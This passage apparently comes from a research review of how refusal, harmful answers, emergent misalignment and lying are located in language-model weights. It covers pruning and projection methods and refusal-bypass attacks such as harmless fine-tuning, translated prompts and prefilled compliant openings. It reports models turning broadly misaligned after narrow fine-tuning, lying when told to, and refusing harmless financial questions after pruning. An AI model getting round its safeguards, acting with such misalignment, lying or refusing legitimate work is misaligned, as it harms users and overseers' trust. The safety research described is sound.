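Wei and colleagues compute one projection from refusals, $\Pi^s$, and another from ordinary responses, $\Pi^u$. The component they attribute to refusal is

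$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\,W$$

where $I$ leaves its input unchanged. $\Pi^s$ keeps the output directions that are important in refusals, and $I - \Pi^u$ then takes out whatever lies along directions that are important in ordinary responses.

Suppose a matrix has two outputs. Ordinary responses use the direction (1, 0) and refusals use (0.8, 0.6). Removing the part of the refusal direction that lies along the ordinary one leaves (0, 0.6), which has 36% of the refusal direction's squared length. The method treats the other 64% as general, even if the model can't refuse without it.

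This should do little harm elsewhere because $\Pi^u(I-\Pi^u) = 0$, so subtracting $\Delta W$ from $W$ doesn't change the matrix's outputs along the ordinary directions for a given input. In the experiments, removing the separated components, about 2.5% of the ranks, left the 7B model's accuracy between 0.57 and 0.59, compared with 0.58 before. Without the projection, removing only the top refusal component out of 4,096 lowered accuracy to 0.38. Removing low-rank components also preserved more accuracy than removing single weights when the effect on refusals was similar.

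Wei and colleagues also took the top 100 directions from each dataset and measured how much the two sets have in common. If $u_1, \dots, u_r$ are the directions for ordinary responses and $s_1, \dots, s_r$ the directions for refusals, each of length 1, the measure is

$$\phi = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(u_i\cdot s_j)^2$$

The overlap is 0 if every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 1 if the two sets span the same space. In the two-output example, it is 0.8² = 0.64. As with single weights, the overlap was lower in MLP layers than in attention layers.

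Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, are much more sceptical that projections can separate safety from general ability. They used SVD to find the main directions in which safety training had changed a base model's weights. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This improved maths in the first case and increased harmfulness in the second, both by more than keeping the part along random directions did. Directions specific to safety should have mattered much less for maths. When the researchers trained on a mixture of the two and removed these directions from the update, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. They found the same pattern in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights.

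This is good evidence against treating the largest weight changes from safety training as a safety component. It's weaker evidence against ActSVD, which looks for the outputs that refusals depend on in a finished model, not the directions in which training moves its weights. A small weight change could have a large effect on refusals, and a search among the largest changes might miss it.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations from harmful and harmless prompts. The two groups varied along many of the same directions, and they conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models. That conclusion seems too strong, because two groups of points can vary along the same directions and still lie on opposite sides of a line.

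### Why a good probe can point to the wrong place

Wei and colleagues found such lines easily. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates two groups of activations with a flat boundary, on the output of each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads. The probes had to tell 420 harmful instructions from 420 harmless ones. About half were more than 95% accurate on instructions held back from training, and even the worst was 78% accurate. Probes in the middle layers did best.

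When Wei and colleagues compared models with the same general accuracy, removing the heads with the most accurate probes disrupted refusals consistently less than set difference did. This suggests that an accurate probe does not mark where refusal is determined, since removing heads there should disrupt refusals more than most other changes.

A probe can show that an activation contains information without showing that the model uses it there. The residual stream passes information to all later layers, so if one part of the model detects harm, hundreds of later heads can carry traces of that information. With so many probes near 100% accuracy, their ranking also means little.

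Some of the gap may come from the size of the units, however. An attention head in this model has about two million weights, so removing one also removes many weights unrelated to harm. The probes also didn't cover the MLP layers, where Wei and colleagues found less overlap between refusal and ordinary text.

### Ratio scores and selective pruning

Another way to combine the two scores is to divide one by the other. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, developed this approach for unlearning, which means removing an ability from a trained model. They call it selective pruning, and score each unit $n$ by

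$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{target}},\,n)}{I(D_{\text{comparison}},\,n) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The units are MLP neurons, or single dimensions inside attention heads. The importance $I$ is a statistic of the unit's activations on a dataset, such as how often they are above zero, their standard deviation or their average absolute size. The average absolute size worked most reliably.

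A ratio can favour different units from a set difference, as four invented neurons show:

| Neuron | Importance, target | Importance, comparison | Ratio with ε close to 0 | Ratio with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.91 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Taking the top two neurons on each dataset gives a target set of {A, B} and a comparison set of {A, D}, so the difference is {B}. The ratio ranks C first when ε is tiny, even though C is almost inactive on both datasets. A larger ε moves C down to third.

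In their main experiment, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove programming ability while keeping the ability to predict general text. They deleted 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for the deleted ones. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code had fallen by around 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when general accuracy had fallen by 20%. The two abilities are therefore partly separable, though removing more of the programming ability also does more damage to general prediction. Python was harder to separate from programming in general than programming was from general text, as one would expect if similar tasks share more neurons.

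The best unit to remove depended on the model. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the drop on code and the drop on general text was 59.6 percentage points with MLP neurons and 28.4 with dimensions of attention heads. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were 46.2 and 46.6. Removing whole attention heads separated code from text much less well in every model Pochinkov and Schoots tried it on. They suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off, makes neurons more specialised. OPT's developers used dropout in the MLP layers, while Pythia's didn't use it. This is only a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in other ways.

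A neuron with a high ratio may still be important for ordinary text. If its importance is 150 on the target data and 50 on the comparison data, its ratio is 3, but 50 may still be a lot. Something like this may have happened when Pochinkov and Schoots applied the method to toxic comments in Llama 2 7B. A first small deletion reduced the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero and barely changed the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. After a second deletion of the same size, the MMLU score fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second deletion removed some neurons with very large activations that the model's normalisation depends on.

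### What separation leaves out

In the set-difference example, the method excludes weights 1 and 2 because the model also uses them for ordinary text, even though they might be essential for refusing. The set sizes that Wei and colleagues report for the 7B model imply that subtraction discarded between about a third and just over half of the top refusal weights when both rankings had equal cut-offs. If the two rankings had been unrelated, it would have discarded only a few per cent.

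The separated set is therefore at best a lower bound on the mechanism. For example, weights that recognise a dangerous subject may also help the model answer ordinary questions about chemistry or law, and the method would exclude them. Using the remaining weights as evidence that refusal has separate machinery would be circular, since the method selected them for being separate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, makes the related point that finding localised components supports the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

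Even calling the set a lower bound assumes that every selected weight contributes to refusing. Some may not, because the two datasets differ in several ways. The target data pair harmful requests with apologetic answers, while the comparison data pair harmless requests with helpful ones. A weight that the model uses to apologise, or to discuss crime in any context, could pass the filter. Better comparison data might include factual discussions of harmful subjects and harmless requests that the model politely declines, such as a request for tomorrow's lottery numbers. This could change the result considerably, given Zhao and colleagues' evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

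Li and colleagues found that the sets of weights selected on different datasets overlapped less after the general-purpose weights were subtracted. This implies that the weights selected most consistently across datasets were disproportionately general-purpose ones.

### Freezing the located weights

Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the top-ranked refusal weights in Llama2-7B-chat would preserve refusals during fine-tuning. They trained the remaining weights on ordinary, harmless instructions, which can still weaken refusals. Freezing helped noticeably only in the shortest training runs. In longer runs it made little difference, even when they froze about two thirds of the model's weights.

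Here Wei and colleagues froze all the top refusal weights, including any that ordinary tasks also use, so the exclusion of shared weights can't easily explain this failure. More likely, the unfrozen weights could still change the inputs to the frozen ones. Suppose the model refuses when a frozen weight of 2, multiplied by its input, exceeds 4. With an input of 3, the product is 6 and the model refuses. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the input falls to 1, the product is 2 and the model no longer refuses, although the frozen weight hasn't changed. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may also create new routes around the original mechanism. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

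A weight can be necessary for refusals in one checkpoint without being enough to preserve them in the next. Ablation tests the effect of removing the weight when everything else stays the same, whereas fine-tuning can leave the weight mostly unchanged while altering the others.

Others report more success with freezing. Qi and colleagues used their own score to identify the weights critical for safety, froze them, and trained only less sensitive weights. They say that this limited the loss of safety to within 1% after 1,000 steps of instruction tuning. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) found that freezing a block of consecutive middle layers, such as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, helped preserve safety. Freezing the layers before or after the block didn't help and sometimes made things worse.

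The comparison with other layers is useful because freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, which alone might protect refusals. But Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the procedure for identifying the block. The experiments also used different models, training data and measures of safety, so it isn't clear whether freezing worked better in the later studies because they found better locations or because they left less of the model free to change in ways that affect refusals.

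## What targeted pruning shows about refusal and harmful answers

Refusing a harmful request and writing a harmful answer are different behaviours and may depend on different weights. Most of the searches described so far looked for the weights behind refusals. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights a model uses to write a harmful answer once something has stopped it from refusing. They call their method Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP) and ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

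### How B-TAP selects weights

Safety-trained models write few harmful answers, so Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in copies of the models and collected harmful answers from those copies. They used 412 harmful requests from AdvBench to score the weights and another 100 to choose the cut-offs. For comparison, they used 412 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca.

For each harmful request and answer, B-TAP computes a SNIP score with its sign:

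$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{request})$$

It then averages the scores over the examples. A weight with a negative score helps the model write the harmful answer, because deleting it raises the loss. B-TAP does not prune weights with positive scores, which work against the answer.

On the ordinary instructions, B-TAP uses the absolute value instead, because here the aim is to protect every weight with a strong influence, whichever direction it pushes in. It takes the weights that help most with harmful answers, subtracts those that matter most for ordinary text, and sets the rest to zero. Four invented weights show the effect:

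| Weight | Signed score, harmful answers | Absolute score, ordinary text | What B-TAP does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.05 | Deletes it |
| B | −0.5 | 0.6 | Keeps it, because ordinary text needs it |
| C | +0.6 | 0.02 | Keeps it, because it opposes harmful answers |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | Keeps it, because it hardly matters |

A search by absolute score would have put weight C at the top of the list for harmful answers.

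Signed scores tend to cancel out when the examples are a model's own answers, but this is much less of a problem for the harmful answers because an altered copy of the model generated them.

Orgad and colleagues also found that removing the chat markup from the examples made the scores work much better. They suspect that the search otherwise selects weights that process the markup.

The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, among those that brought harmfulness below 0.1 on the 100 held-back requests. The resulting sets contain about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

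### The effect on harmful answers

An intact model refuses most harmful requests, so a fall in harmful answers is hard to interpret unless refusals are bypassed or weakened. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested the models under eight kinds of attack that do this. The requests came from five categories of a separate collection, HEx-PHI, except for the very long prompts, which used another benchmark. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

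| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after | Qwen2.5-32B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Translated requests with added instructions | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Very long prompts | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Every score fell, but by very different amounts. The removed weights accounted for nearly all the harmfulness under translation, but less than half of it when Llama received very long prompts.

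The hardest of the main tests weakened the model's refusals and supplied the beginning of a compliant answer. In this test, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, which gives a necessity of 1 − 0.35/0.67, or 0.48. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The results looked considerably better on the held-back AdvBench requests, where harmfulness fell by 82% to 95% and TriviaQA scores dropped by no more than five percentage points. But those figures come from each model's best setting, which was chosen using the same requests, and the requests came from the same collection as the scoring data. The HEx-PHI results are a better guide to how much the weights matter, and they suggest that a good deal of the ability to give harmful answers survives in two of the three models.

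The pruned models typically went back to refusing, even after an opening that seemed to agree to the request. When the researchers also weakened refusal, the models often produced repetitive or incoherent text. The coherence of their trivia answers barely changed, so this doesn't look like general damage.

### The cost to other abilities

After pruning, Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64%, and its average accuracy on six reasoning and language tests fell from 63% to 58%. The 14B Qwen model lost about four points on each. Instruction following declined most. Orgad and colleagues found that the pruned models were more cautious and refused too often, which suggests that some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusals.

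Standard tests can miss this kind of damage, so the researchers wrote a set of harmless questions about financial advice, a subject in which models also learn to refuse certain requests. Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the share of replies that began with an apology rose from zero to 73% for the 14B model and 46% for the 32B model.

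The selected weights affect harmful answers, but at least in Llama they also affect harmless answers on subjects close to those the model has learned to refuse.

### Three controls

Orgad and colleagues tested whether deleting any weights of similar sizes in the same places would have had this effect. They drew random sets that had the same number of weights in each matrix as the selected set and almost the same distribution of magnitudes, but no weights in common with it. Deleting these changed neither harmfulness nor general ability, which rules out the number, size and rough position of the weights as explanations. This is a fairly weak test, though, because deleting so few random weights from a large model hardly affects anything.

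A harder comparison kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the same number from immediately below them. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less than deleting the top-ranked weights did. The difference was largest in the Qwen models and under the strongest attack. In Llama the difference was modest, though deleting the lower-ranked weights harmed instruction following more. The ranking is therefore informative, but it has no sharp cutoff between weights that contribute to harmful answers and weights that don't.

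Orgad and colleagues also tested whether B-TAP could separate any ability from the others. They applied it to the models' answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, but it couldn't isolate factual knowledge. Harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy in all three models. They conclude that separability depends on the ability and that the method doesn't guarantee it, though they allow that other abilities might be separable too.

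This control is less convincing than the other two. Harmful answers need facts, and the classifier gives higher scores to answers with specific facts, so a model that loses facts should produce less harmful answers however its weights are organised, whereas answering trivia doesn't require any willingness to write malware. The models also wrote the trivia answers themselves, and signed gradients tend to cancel on a model's own outputs, leaving noise. A fairer control would be another narrow behaviour, such as writing limericks. Pochinkov and Schoots could partly separate programming from general text, so harmful answers are probably not unusual in being separable.

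### Transfer between kinds of harm

If the selected weights stored information about malware, deleting them should not affect how the model responds to requests for hate speech. Orgad and colleagues scored the weights using requests from one category and tested the pruned model on another, excluding requests that belonged to both. For example, when they scored on malware and tested on privacy, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data.

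For almost every pair of harm categories, pruning the weights selected for one substantially reduced harmful answers in the other. The sets of weights selected for different harm categories overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with the set selected for trivia.

The weights therefore do something that different harmful answers have in common, which Orgad and colleagues describe as a shared mechanism for harmful responses. It could also be a mechanism for answering whatever the model has learned to refuse, since harmful requests and refused requests mostly overlap in these models. The spillover onto financial advice fits this second description better, because those questions were harmless but similar to refused ones. Testing harmful requests that a model had never learned to refuse would help distinguish the two explanations.

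### Producing, refusing, explaining and detecting

Orgad and colleagues next tested whether pruned models still understood harm. They asked the models to explain why a request was harmful and, separately, to answer yes or no when asked whether it was harmful. A model that always gave the same answer would get a detection score of 50%.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-14B, intact | Qwen2.5-14B, pruned |
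|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Detection of harmful requests | 98.5% | 84% | 99.5% | 89% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Harmful answers nearly disappeared. Explanation and detection declined much less, but the damage wasn't trivial. For example, the pruned Llama called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%.

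The first three rows come from tests in which the researchers supplied the start of the reply. Without this help, the pruned Qwen model refused 99% of requests for an explanation and 91% of the yes/no questions, although it had refused almost none of either before pruning. Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal blocks access to abilities the model still has. But for explanations, the researchers supplied the first few words of an expected answer, which may have made the explanations look better than the model could have managed alone.

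The reverse experiment weakened refusals and left the models able to write fluent harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues call the two results a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for two abilities that can each be damaged without damaging the other. But weakening refusals did affect the understanding of harm. After one such intervention, the score for the Qwen model's explanations fell to 2.4 out of 5. The model said that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

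The searches for explanation and detection weights gave less clear results. Deleting Qwen's explanation weights lowered the quality of its explanations to 3.7, but also raised its harmfulness from 0.17 to 0.51. In Llama, deleting the weights found by the same kind of search made the model incoherent on harmful subjects, while its trivia answers stayed accurate.

Deleting Qwen's detection weights made it answer "no" to nearly every request, harmful or not. Orgad and colleagues say its other abilities stayed largely intact, yet its average on the six reasoning and language tests dropped from 66% to 51%. At least one of those tests consists of yes/no questions, so the search may have found weights that help the model say "yes" rather than weights that detect harm. In Llama, the researchers found no way to remove detection without destroying factual accuracy and coherence.

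The sets of weights for the four abilities had little in common, with an intersection over union below 0.033 for every pair. A low figure can be misleading when the sets differ greatly in size. Orgad and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.02% between two sets of refusal weights in Llama, although deleting either set had similar effects on behaviour. One set was about 2,600 times larger than the other, so if this overlap is also intersection over union, it could not have exceeded about 0.04% even if the larger set had contained all of the smaller one.

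### Where the weights sit

A gate should be located in one part of the model. Orgad and colleagues tested this by deleting only the selected weights within a run of consecutive layers. For refusals, deleting those in five to seven middle or upper-middle layers of each model (11% to 16% of the total) had about the same effect as deleting the whole set. For harmful answers, matching the effect of the whole set required a run of half the layers in Llama, and no run of that length was enough in the Qwen models.

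This is reasonable evidence that the weights for harmful answers are more spread out. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the refusal weights here came from Wei and colleagues' method, which selects far more weights. A few layers can therefore still contain many deletions.

### Recovery after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the pruned models on a small number of harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers. Pruning had therefore probably not erased the relevant knowledge, since so little training could hardly have put it back. However, a second language model, acting as judge, rated the restored answers as less useful to an attacker than answers from unpruned models after the same fine-tuning. Some of the restored answers had numbered steps and the right vocabulary but no usable content.

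The recovery means that the weights are necessary only in the checkpoint that Orgad and colleagues tested. With further training, a model that starts without those weights can produce much the same output.

### When separability appears during training

Orgad and colleagues suspected that safety training makes the ability to give harmful answers depend on a smaller and more distinct set of weights. They call this mechanistic compression. They tested it by measuring how far pruning could reduce harmfulness before general accuracy dropped by a fixed amount.

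OLMo-3-7B is useful here because its developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The table shows the largest fall in harmfulness achieved while losing at most 5 or 10 percentage points on TriviaQA. For the first column of results, the researchers supplied the opening of a compliant answer. For the other two, they also weakened refusals, but only in the instruction-tuned versions.

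| Checkpoint | Opening supplied, up to 5 points lost | Refusals also weakened, up to 5 points lost | Refusals also weakened, up to 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining | 37.1% | – | – |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | – | – |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.0% | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% | 95.6% |

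After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, pruning seems to reduce harmful answers very well, but the reduction drops to 38.5% when refusals are weakened. Pruning had mostly made this checkpoint refuse more, raising its rate of refusals and warnings from 46% to 96%. Starting with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour one of two answers over the other, pruning also impaired harmful answers in models with weakened refusals.

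Other models fit the pattern. Within the five-point limit, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 47.5% in the pretrained Llama model it was made from. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, the reduction was only 12.2% with refusals weakened. The pretrained Qwen models were an apparent exception, with reductions of over 93%. However, they already refused or gave warnings in 40% to 48% of cases, perhaps because their pretraining data included examples of refusals.

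Separability also depends on model size. Among the Qwen instruct models, the weights were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a significant trade-off at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

The sequence is the best evidence that safety training changes how harmful answers depend on the weights, rather than only adding refusals. It can't show that preference training is the cause, because each OLMo checkpoint has also had more training overall than the one before, and each stage used different examples. Orgad and colleagues say that settling this would take a more controlled experiment. For example, two copies of a model could be given the same amount of training, with safety examples for only one of them.

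### Unsafe tickets

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, had a similar aim but avoided gradients, which take more memory to compute. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can perform the same task on their own. They suppose that safety-trained models still contain subnetworks for unsafe output, left over from pretraining.

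The researchers collected safe and unsafe answers from the model itself, computed Wanda scores on the answer tokens only, and divided each weight's unsafe score by its safe score. They then removed 10% of the weights in whichever matrix looked most involved and recomputed the scores, repeating this until they had removed 3% of the weights in total. A version that tracked several candidate sequences of deletions at once gave the best results.

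In Mistral-7B-Instruct, unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.17%. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and the quality of ordinary answers dropped from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Deleting 3% of the weights in a single pass worked far worse, with 11.2% unsafe answers and a quality score of 2.70. Two larger Mistral models showed the same pattern, with smaller increases in refusals.

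The ratio has a consequence that matters for location. If the size of each input is measured separately, as in the original Wanda score, then

$$\frac{|W_{ij}|\,\|X^{\text{unsafe}}_j\|}{|W_{ij}|\,\|X^{\text{safe}}_j\| + \varepsilon} \approx \frac{\|X^{\text{unsafe}}_j\|}{\|X^{\text{safe}}_j\|}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is small. The weight cancels. If an input has size 6 in unsafe answers and 2 in safe ones, every weight that multiplies it scores about 3, whether the weight is 0.01 or 2. The search would then find inputs, and the columns of weights attached to them, rather than individual weights.

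This may also explain which matrices the method chose. In all three Mistral models, every deletion was in either the output matrix of an attention layer or the second matrix of an MLP. Si and colleagues conclude that these matrices contribute strongly to unsafe behaviour. But the inputs to an MLP's second matrix are hidden units, many of which are active on some texts and nearly inactive on others, so they can produce extreme ratios for many reasons. Comparing two harmless subjects, such as cookery and law, would show whether the method picks the same matrices there too.

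The larger difference from B-TAP is in the tests. Si and colleagues found that pruning cut the success rates of four automated attacks from 46–54% to 1–22%, but they didn't measure harmful answers with refusals disabled. Their pruned Mistral refused 93.2% of harmful requests, up from 55.7%, and assigned a higher probability to the first words of a refusal. A model that had only become readier to refuse could produce all of these results. Orgad and colleagues' result for a later version of Mistral-7B-Instruct also suggests this, since pruning that model had little effect once its refusals were weakened. So the 3% of weights that Si and colleagues removed affect the balance between refusing and answering, but it is unclear whether the model needs them to write harmful answers.

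### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from answering harmful requests because the user asks for nothing harmful.

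Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to test whether the spread depends on particular weights. They used three sets of examples, covering bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each set, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 further questions on the same subject. They used these answers to score the weights, deleted the selected weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

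A judge model rated the replies to eight open-ended questions. A reply counted as emergent misalignment if it was badly misaligned, coherent, and outside the subject of the fine-tuning. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the version pruned before fine-tuning suggested couples therapy.

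Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every model and subject, and pruning weights selected with one subject usually reduced the misalignment that spread from another. Pruning random weights of matching size had no such effect. Deleting the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less, so emergent misalignment and harmful answers seem to depend on largely different weights. Pruning sometimes had side effects, most clearly a significant drop in coding ability when the 14B Qwen model was pruned for dangerous sports advice.

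A pruned model that had failed to learn the bad advice would also show less spread. To check for this, Orgad and colleagues rated how strongly the models gave the bad advice they were trained on, with the same 1,000 questions they had used to select the weights. After fine-tuning, the pruned and unpruned models scored almost the same, and both scored far above models that had not been fine-tuned.

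Pruning had a surprisingly lasting effect on the spread of malicious behaviour to other topics. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of bad advice did not restore this spread, although a small number of harmful examples largely restored harmful answers. This may be because fine-tuning on harmful answers directly trains the missing ability, whereas a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming malicious about anything else.

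In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the same phenomenon in attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the same three subjects and ranked 368 heads by how far each one's output moved the original model towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model while it wrote its answers:

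| Fine-tuning subject | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and their rates are averages over ten sets. The test used nine questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but for each subject the selected heads did better than all ten random sets. The results show that misalignment passes through the selected heads, but not that fine-tuning created it there, since the replacement also undoes changes from earlier layers.

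Nadaf's results weaken the case that emergent misalignment has a location in the weights. Nadaf found a small set of directions in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Orgad and colleagues also used, and removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Removing the same directions from the weight updates had no effect, and three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning left the misalignment in place.

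These findings don't directly contradict those of Orgad and colleagues, who deleted individual weights before fine-tuning. Nadaf edited the weights afterwards, when the model had already learned to behave badly. The weights that allow misalignment to spread during training may not be the ones that maintain it later. Deleting B-TAP's weights from an already misaligned model would test this.

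## What has been located for honesty and truthfulness

Refusal is fairly easy to recognise from the text alone, but dishonesty is harder because the same false sentence can have several causes. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, it may never have learned the correct answer. It may have learned it but failed to use it, perhaps because the mistake is common in its training data. Or a user may have told it to lie, so that it gives an answer it represents as false.

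### Truthfulness, hallucination and lying

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) calls a model truthful if it avoids false statements, and honest if it avoids statements it does not "believe". All three Sydney answers are untruthful, but only the last is clearly dishonest.

The distinction between honesty and truthfulness makes sense only if a model can represent a statement as false and still make it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models have a simple internal signal for truth, which mostly tracks agreement with the training data, and that their answers sometimes contradict this signal.

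Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, define two rates:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{true answer})$$

$$P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{true answer}\mid\text{reason to lie})$$

The lying rate applies only to questions the model can answer. If a model is right 95% of the time when asked plainly and 4% of the time when told to lie, its hallucination rate is 5% and its lying rate is 96%. The lying rate would mean little without the hallucination rate, because a model also gives false answers when it doesn't know the correct ones.

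TruthfulQA, a benchmark of about 800 questions that invite popular misconceptions, measures truthfulness rather than honesty. One question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. A model can get this question wrong for any of the three reasons.

The choice of measure affects what a search can find. If the target data are wrong trivia answers and the comparison data are right ones, the two sets also differ in whether the model had learned the fact. The search may then find weights involved in recall, or in handling unfamiliar names. If the two sets instead contain answers to the same questions, given with and without an instruction to lie, the model's knowledge is the same in both, but the search may find weights that help the model follow instructions of any kind.

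### What pruning does to signals of falsehood

Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, tested whether ordinary pruning damages the activations that separate true statements from false ones. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", in positive and negated forms, on six topics. They recorded the residual stream at the last token, trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Then they removed half the model's weights with the pruning method Wanda and trained new probes on the pruned model, so any loss of accuracy can't be the result of reusing probes trained on the original model.

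The pruning method Wanda normally removes the same share of weights from every layer. Fu and colleagues tried to protect the layers that matter most for truth. For each layer, they divided the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group, then averaged this ratio over the dimensions of the residual stream. The result, a measure of separability, was highest around layers 10 to 15. Their first method removed fewer weights from layers with high separability and more from the others.

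It did slightly worse than plain Wanda. They then used an existing method that protects layers with many outliers, which are weights whose Wanda scores are more than five times the layer's average. Their final method uses the outlier rule for the first ten layers and separability for the rest, and adjusts each layer's share so that pruning still removes half the weights. The table shows average accuracy on twelve sets of statements for a standard probe and one that treats negation separately.

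| Pruning method | Logistic regression | Probe that treats negation separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| Wanda, equal shares | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| Shares set by separability | 77.5% | 84.4% |
| Shares set by outliers | 79.9% | 87.8% |
| Combined method | 80.8% | 87.9% |

A third kind of probe, which learns without labels, dropped from 82% to 55% under Wanda, barely better than guessing.

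The combined method recovers only a small part of the loss, and its advantage over the outlier rule is no larger than the variation between runs. In Llama-2-13B-chat, with the usual calibration data, the negation-aware probe did slightly worse after the combined method than after plain Wanda. Wanda also lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy on yes/no reading questions from 82.5% to 60.5%, so the damage isn't specific to truth.

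The first method protected the layers where truth is easiest to read. This didn't help, although the differences are small, probably because those layers depend on what earlier layers computed, and the method removed more weights from the earlier layers.

None of this locates the weights behind truthfulness. The combined method sets how many weights each layer keeps, while ordinary Wanda scores determine which ones. The main evidence is also predictive, and it concerns statements given to the model rather than statements it generates. Fu and colleagues use "lie detection" and "hallucination detection" interchangeably, but their probes can't distinguish lies from hallucinations.

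### Heads involved in instructed lying

Campbell and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b-chat on true and false statements so easy that a much smaller model judged them correctly with over 85% confidence. Under the best prompts, Llama-2-70b-chat was right more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% of the time when told to lie. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have used information about which statements were true to be wrong so often when told to lie.

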